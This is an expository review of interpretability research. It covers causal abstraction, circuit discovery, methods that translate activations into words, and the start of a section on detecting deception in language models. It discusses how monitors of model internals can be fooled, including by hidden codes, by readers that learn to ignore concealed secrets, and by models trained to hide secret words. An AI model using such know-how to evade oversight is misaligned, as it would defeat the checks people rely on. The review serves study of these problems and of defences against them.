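Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the translation, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. Any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved this for almost all transformers, ignoring rounding.
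- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the reason is that if an activation determines the input, a flexible enough map can compute every variable in the algorithm from that activation. When an intervention mixes values from different inputs, the map can send the mixture to an activation that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map works like an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

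The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On the task with two pairs, a linear map gave high accuracy in the early layers of a small trained network and much lower accuracy in the third. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared, so it may reflect the choice of map rather than where the network stores its variables.

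The experiments also included networks that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. One test used sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, where the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names.

| Network | Solves the task? | Match with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for pairs, trained | Yes | Near perfect |
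| Small network for pairs, random weights | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Near perfect |
| Pythia, 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | High, but reduced |
| Pythia, all four sizes, random weights | No | 100% |

A language model with random weights doesn't run any algorithm for finding the recipient of a gift. The learned map must have done the computation, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer it is supposed to read from the network.

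For one algorithm, the match stayed near 50% with every kind of map. In this algorithm, the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, because the activations seemed to contain the first object. If so, a perfect map exists and their method failed to find it. In practice, researchers can't match every algorithm to every network, but a failed match may only mean that the search was too limited.

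Hilary Putnam raised this problem in philosophy in 1988, when he argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, saying that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. Many philosophers assumed that causal requirements would block the argument. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that requiring the mapping to hold under patching is not enough, and that we must also limit which mappings are allowed.

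### The same function with different representations

Different networks can also compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, where the activation is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. If $Q$ is a rotation, the distances between activations also stay the same, but other choices of $Q$ can change them.

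Suppose that two inputs have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the output weights are (1, −1). The outputs are 1 and −1. Now let

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2Q^{-1} = (1, -20).$$

The activations become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are almost identical, but the outputs are still 1 and $1 - 2 = -1$. A researcher who compared the activations would conclude that the first network represents the two inputs as unrelated and the second represents them as nearly the same.

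Braun and colleagues derived every solution for such networks and showed that the activations can take almost any arrangement. In one solution to a task about a hierarchy of items, the items' activations form the shape of an elephant. The researchers also took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits and changed its activations on 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

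Nobody would get an elephant from ordinary training, and Braun and colleagues asked what rules it out. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the *weights* does. The networks that tolerate it best minimise

$$\lVert W_1X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ contains all the training inputs. In the example above, this sum is 4 for the first network and about 403 for the second, where an error of 0.05 in the second number of the activation changes the output by a whole point. The minimum fixes the similarities between activations, and these reflect the structure of the task. Training that favours small weights may have a similar effect, which could be why real networks so often have sensible-looking representations. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of training rather than a general rule.

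Their result is mainly a warning about comparing networks. It also matters for probes, because a linear decoder fitted to one of these networks quickly stopped working as they moved through others that compute exactly the same function. It is weaker evidence against explaining one particular network, because we can read that network's weights. And if we allow linear translations, the two networks in the example need not have different explanations. Translations can be chained, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, so an algorithm matched to the first network carries over to the second.

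### The cost of searching

In the network with four neurons, we could check all 16 subsets. For larger networks, we'd need a method that doesn't check every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many circuit discovery problems are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size.

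One of these problems is finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on a single input. This is hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit even close to the smallest possible size. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output is also NP-hard. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is probably harder, because checking even one candidate can take too long. A network that takes 100 binary values has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs.

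*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) reports a similar result for neuroscience. Finding the neurons vital to a behaviour is intractable in circuits with feedback, partly because simulating such circuits is also intractable.

Researchers find circuits anyway, usually by removing one component at a time and leaving it out if its removal does little harm. Adolfi and colleagues explain that such methods are good at the easier problem of finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though the rest of the circuit may be superfluous.

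In the four-neuron network, the explanation we find depends on the order in which we try to remove neurons. If we remove $n_3$ and $n_4$ first, we end up with $n_1$ and $n_2$. If we remove $n_1$ and then $n_2$, we end up with $n_3$ and $n_4$. If we try $n_2$ first, we have to keep it, because removing it breaks the full network. We can then remove $n_1$ but not $n_3$ or $n_4$, so the final circuit is $n_2$, $n_3$ and $n_4$, even though $n_2$ does nothing useful in it.

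Trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easy to find even though the problem is hard in the worst case, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also show how to convert the single-input problems into Boolean satisfiability, a well-studied logic problem that is just as hard in the worst case but that existing programs often solve in practice. Worst-case hardness does rule out a general-purpose method that is fast and always right. It is a separate problem from non-identifiability, because a unique circuit could still be infeasible to find, and a circuit that is easy to find could be one of thousands.

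### Choosing between explanations that fit

The most direct answer to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the mappings, usually to linear ones. This helped in their experiments. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned to name the recipient, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map matched at every stage of training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may add something that isn't in the model.

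The restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had been found to be stored nonlinearly, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear storage stronger and point out that a method that assumes linearity can't be used to test it. They recommend deciding case by case. Restricting the maps also doesn't help us choose between the two circuits in the four-neuron network, which we found without any translation.

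Preferring the simplest explanation assumes that training favours simple mechanisms and that our measure of simplicity matches the network's. The second assumption can fail with sparse autoencoders, because the sparsest description isn't always the one the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for accuracy and minimal size. Sometimes a symmetry of the network turns one minimal explanation into another. For example, if a network contains two identical copies of a neuron and needs only one, no reasonable standard of simplicity could favour either copy. And where finding the smallest circuit is infeasible, researchers can't be sure which explanation is simplest.

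Testing explanations on new inputs seems more promising to me, because it exposed the lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match broke down. Their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so a routine test on held-out data would have missed the problem. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that would expose a false explanation, so researchers must be able to guess how it might fail. Explanations that give the same output on every input, like the two circuits, will pass any such test, and only interventions can tell them apart.

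Some researchers see less of a problem, because one system can have several correct descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that neurons, feature directions and circuits describe a computation at different scales and needn't exclude one another. For example, a processor can be correctly described as adding two numbers or as passing carries between logic gates. This argument works when one description is a coarser version of the other, which causal abstraction can check, but not when two algorithms at the same level predict different results for the same intervention.

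The standard definition also treats a match as all or nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this leaves no way to compare partial explanations, and most explanations of large models are partial.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs identifiability. An engineer may only need an explanation that works for a particular task, and one of several valid circuits may be enough for steering a model or detecting an error. But one circuit isn't enough for disabling a behaviour. Someone who had found only $n_3$ and $n_4$ could remove both, expecting the network to stop recognising a single 1, and the network would still give the right answer to every input.

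## Can another language model translate activations into words?

Probes, dictionaries and circuits all produce something researchers still have to interpret, such as a score, a direction or a group of neurons. Several groups have tried to skip this step by giving one model's activations to a second language model, the reader, and having it describe them in words. Any training changes only the reader, not the model under study. PRISM, which recovered instructions from activations, works this way.

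Unlike a probe, a language model can write any sentence, including a fluent one about something that isn't in the activation. The main methods differ in how much they restrict what the model can write.

### Single words

The *logit lens* needs no training at all. It treats an activation $h$ from an earlier layer as if it were the final one, rescaling it and multiplying it by the model's stored matrix $W_U$ to score every token, and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

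$$\mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, this assumes that earlier layers represent things in the same coordinates as the last one. The *Jacobian lens* tries to correct for the difference. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the study for which the company's researchers developed it. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The researchers computed such tables at a large number of token positions and averaged them into one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. The lens multiplies $h$ by this matrix first:

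$$\mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Suppose the last layer represents "Texas" as (1, 0) and "Austin" as (0, 1). An earlier layer represents them the other way round, and later layers swap the two numbers. The earlier layer's activation for "Texas" is then (0, 1), which the logit lens wrongly decodes as "Austin". The Jacobian of those later layers is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the Jacobian lens turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and decodes it as "Texas".

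*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the study's core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, and that both lenses work but the Jacobian lens works better. The attempt on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, failed. One weakness of the method is that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

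All these lenses return only a list of tokens. A lens could list "Russian", for example, but the list wouldn't show whether the text, the user or the expected reply was Russian.

### Questions about an activation

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, gets longer answers without training a reader. Researchers insert an activation into a second run with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and let the model continue. But the model never learned to read activations supplied this way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on short texts, using only the last activation of Llama-3.1-8B. Patchscopes' answers about each text's gist and details averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

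LatentQA, which averaged 0.48 in the same test, trains the reader on questions with known answers. For example, researchers might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the reader to answer questions about what the model is doing. *Activation oracles* extend this to about a million training examples, adding yes-or-no questions and tasks that involve predicting the tokens around an activation.

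Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activation enters the oracle. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer its own activation $r$ at each placeholder becomes

$$\tilde{r} = r + s\,\lVert r \rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is an activation from the model under study and $s$ is normally 1. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of $h$, scaled to a length it is used to.

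Researchers must already know the answers to the questions they use to train these readers. Any question also gives the reader a hint, so a reader asked whether a model represents its user as Russian may answer yes based on the question alone.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it puts the activation into English instead of dictionary entries. It has two parts:

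- The *verbalizer* (AV) is a copy of the model under study. It receives one activation in place of a token and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
- The *reconstructor* (AR) is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the explanation and has to rebuild the activation.

Training minimises the average squared error of the rebuilt activation,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

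where $z$ is the explanation and every activation is first scaled to length one. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations differ from the average by a squared distance of 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

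This loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable. When the verbalizer started as a plain copy of the model, it wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation as input. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the snippets, so its summaries were guesses about the activations.

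The verbalizer then goes through reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to better reconstructions more likely and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. The final NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The method requires a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and explaining a single activation means generating about 500 tokens.

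Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two parts were passing information through a hidden code, such as the order of the paragraphs. Shuffling an explanation's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A rhyme and a wrong language

The reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit.

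The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results, $\Delta$. They then steered the model with this direction at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

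Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token in the formula and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

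The most convincing case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same pattern in four more conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

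This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Most readings of activations lack this kind of independent record. The NLA gave the researchers a good idea of what to look for, but it did not identify the faulty data.

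### Invented details

NLA explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check each against the text. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were supported, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details, such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

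In the analysis, claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the error is not a reliable test of any single claim. The researchers advise reading for repeated themes and distrusting specifics.

These checks work only for claims about the text. They can't test claims that the model suspects or is planning something, which are the main reason to build an NLA. Those claims may be more or less accurate than claims about the text. The same uncertainty applies when Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested.

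### Why good reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true

Training would remove falsehoods by itself if a false explanation always led to a poor reconstruction. In August 2026, researchers tested this by repeating Anthropic's training on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different warm starts. In one run, every summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 12% of training, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without carrying information about the activation.

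In another run, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. The table compares the resulting NLA with one given a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
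| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate, whereas the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in Anthropic's larger models. The model and training set here were small, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact figures probably don't apply to other NLAs.

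The false descriptions still contained information about the text, which helps explain the result. Claude usually stayed near the topic and quoted the text's last word correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. A reconstructor can also learn which kinds of false statements tend to go with which kinds of text.

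Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general point. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" whenever the text is about dogs and "dog" whenever it is about cats. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds every activation as well as before, but a human reader is wrong every time. For any one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ of the explanations,

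$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

If an invertible mapping $\sigma$ is applied to the verbalizer's words and the reconstructor undoes it, every reconstruction score stays the same. So even a high score can't guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean. In practice, the warm start and the penalty for drifting are mainly what keep the explanations in ordinary English.

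Real NLAs seem to have a different problem, which is that their explanations are too vague about details. Denamganaï took 96 conversations and had a model write short, true descriptions of each. The model then edited each one into as many as eight rivals, changing one or two claims. A monitor had to pick out the true description using the transcript, the activation or the NLA's explanation. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true description. Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor:

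$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

For example, a score of 0.615 with a floor of 0.563 is a gain of 12%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Its first column of figures comes from an easier test, in which the rival descriptions were true of other conversations and guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence and reader | Score against other conversations | Gain against altered descriptions | Gain when the true description is reworded |
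|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language model | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA explanation, language model | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA explanation, reconstructor | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, linear probe | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations were good enough to identify the conversation but contained little that would expose a false detail. The last two readers relied largely on wording, since their gains were no longer distinguishable from zero after rewording. For Gemma-3-12B, a language model gained about 25% from reading the explanations, 19% from an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% from the logit lens. Denamganaï attributes the explanations' weakness to the training, which does not require them to rule out similar but false alternatives. The probe also did badly, though, so a single activation may not hold these details in an accessible form.

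Anyone with the transcript could answer all these questions without an NLA. Denamganaï's other experiment tested monitors on a question that the transcript can't settle. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had caused the answer. Running Qwen without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them gained no more than 8%.

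### Whose knowledge do the words express?

Even a correct answer may come from the reader model's own weights. For example, if the model is given the activation from "the United States" and asked for the currency, it may decode only the country from the activation and produce "dollar" from what it learned in training.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They repeated a standard test of six relations, with each model reading its own activations. For comparison, they also gave each model the original text and the question without the activations.

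| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Activations gave no advantage on average, so a good score on this test isn't evidence that a reader conveys privileged information. In another experiment, a separate model tried to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary language model then answered from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LatentQA on most of the relations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track their NLAs' progress.

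Li and colleagues then tested LatentQA on facts that only the model under study had been trained on. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained Llama on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by a person's name, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and LatentQA's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts Llama had learned. When they invented the countries too, LatentQA never named the right one.

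In the reverse experiment, only the reader was trained on the invented people, not the model under study. A faithful reader should then have found nothing about them. LatentQA still gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers were probably correct by chance, but at least some clearly came from the reader's own training.

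The failures with invented facts are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues trained both models on a larger set of invented people, a linear probe on the activations identified the people's attributes only 18–38% of the time. The activations may have held little information about those attributes for the translating model to report.

Other experiments show that oracles can report information that is in the activations but not in the text. Torrielli and colleagues used models that had each been trained to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever writing it. They gave the oracles activations from a prompt such as "Hint me", which doesn't contain the word either. Four oracles named the right word in 17–65% of cases, so they must have got it from the activations.

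Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs activations that no text had produced. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", which should give something close to "queen". Across many such analogies and four models, the explanations mentioned the target word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the NLA never mentioned the target given only the activation for the starting word ("king" in this example), it did so for the combination 77–82% of the time. An NLA applied to the difference in activations between a model with a secret word and its original version also revealed most of the secret words. So the verbalizer does respond to what is in the activation, even though it adds details that are not there.

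A model might be better than other models at translating its own activations into words, since it already uses them. Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe their own features and found that a model generally did this better than a different model could, even a more capable one. Experiments with LatentQA had similar results. Ministral got at most 20% right on each relation when it read Llama's activations, while Llama got 41–84% right when it read its own.

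Any advantage a model has in reading its own activations may depend on how researchers train the reader. Zhao and colleagues had both Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B reconstruct texts from Llama's activations, with an adapter to connect the two models. Llama scored higher at first (0.458 against 0.389), but after four rounds of further training, Qwen was slightly ahead (0.624 against 0.608).

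### Blind spots, confidence and fewer inventions

Training a reader on the model it will examine can also make it worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret, then trained a reader, called an activation oracle, on the activations of each version. In the clearest comparison, oracles trained on the original Qwen named the examined model's secret word 94% of the time. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

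A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers, the word became much more probable again. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in nearly all the activations it was trained on but was never part of a correct answer. An auditor who trained an oracle on a suspect model could likewise teach it to ignore whatever the model is hiding. However, the experiments used artificial secrets in a single type of model.

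An oracle would be more useful if it could indicate how likely its answers are to be right. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles' confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Asking for a confidence number from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal for any of the four oracles. In one example with the secret word "blue", an oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the samples agreed worked much better, with 75% agreement for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

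Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words gave the most accurate answers and best separated the right ones from the wrong ones. But this requires a list that contains the right answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret won't have. Accuracy also depended on the layer, and for one oracle it was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

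Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce fabrications by separating reading from answering. Their reader is given no question and only tries to reconstruct the original text. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction, so people can see whether the reconstruction already contained a mistake or the second model introduced it. To improve the reader, they sampled several reconstructions of each text and trained it to favor those that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. With Qwen3-4B as the reader, the overall score on Llama's activations rose from 0.389 to 0.624. The best earlier method scored 0.492.

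The reader became more repetitive after this training. In 37% of its outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions, up from under 2% before. The same language model supplied the rewards and judged the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. Because this approach aims to recover the original text, its readings are easier to check against a known answer, but they reveal little about what the model was doing with that text, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

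## Can internal states reveal deception, or a belief that the model is being tested?

Researchers can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but they have no comparable record of what a model believes or intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A false statement alone doesn't qualify, because the model may be mistaken or may be writing a villain's lines for a story the user requested.

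To train or test a deception detector, researchers need examples labelled honest and deceptive, and they have to infer those labels from the model's behaviour. But a model that deceives well behaves much like an honest one, so the labels are hard to infer. This is also why a reliable reading of its internal states would be valuable.

### Readers that learn from human answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the central difficulty with a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that looks the same on camera. The AI may represent the theft internally, because it has to track the thief's actions to predict the footage, but people who watch the footage would say the diamond is safe.

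To find out what the AI knows, its owners could train a second model, a reader, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's activations. They would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. A reader that translates what the activations represent about the diamond would get all of these right, but so would a reader that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. The two disagree only when the person would be wrong, and the owners can't label those cases correctly. If a few of them get into the training set with the wrong label, the reader that imitates people scores higher than the one that translates the activations.

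This is another problem of identifiability, so more examples of the same kind don't solve it. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translating reader, such as penalising complicated or slow readers, and described cases in which each could fail. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so their report doesn't show that the wrong reader is likely in practice. But LatentQA and activation oracles also learn from questions with known answers, and good scores on those questions don't show how these methods behave on questions that people would get wrong.

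### The search for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human answers, which may be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activation at the end of each. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

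A linear probe gives the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the average of

$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The loss has two terms, neither of which uses the correct answers. The first penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain probabilities, since otherwise the probe could avoid any loss by giving 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

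Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, adjusted to balance the two possible answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models' outputs, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. This suggests that activations can still indicate the right answer when outputs become less accurate, though the evidence comes from one model.

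The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a consistent probe has the same loss if we replace every probability $p$ with $1 - p$. Burns and colleagues used labels to identify and report the more accurate reading, although they also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels in principle.

A more serious problem is that truth isn't the only property with a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency condition. To see why, compare a probe for truth with one that answers "Yes" to every question about an animal and "No" to all others:

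| Question | Right answer | Truth probe: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Animal probe: $p^+$, $p^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, but the animal probe gets half of them wrong. A linear probe can follow such a pattern only if the activations already combine the topic with the answer that ends the text, much as a linear reader needed an extra neuron to read parity. Truth requires a similar combination, since whether a text is true depends on both the question and the answer.

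Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in real models. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each text, the probe could detect the added word instead, and when the texts mentioned a character's opinion, it could detect that opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

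Levinstein and Herrmann raised a philosophical version of this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect a property such as "most people believe this" or "scientists accept this", since these properties match truth on ordinary facts and behave much like it under negation. They also found that probes trained on labeled, simple factual statements often failed on statements containing a negation. But they reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. They consider it an open empirical question whether models have beliefs, one that these probes had not answered.

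### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

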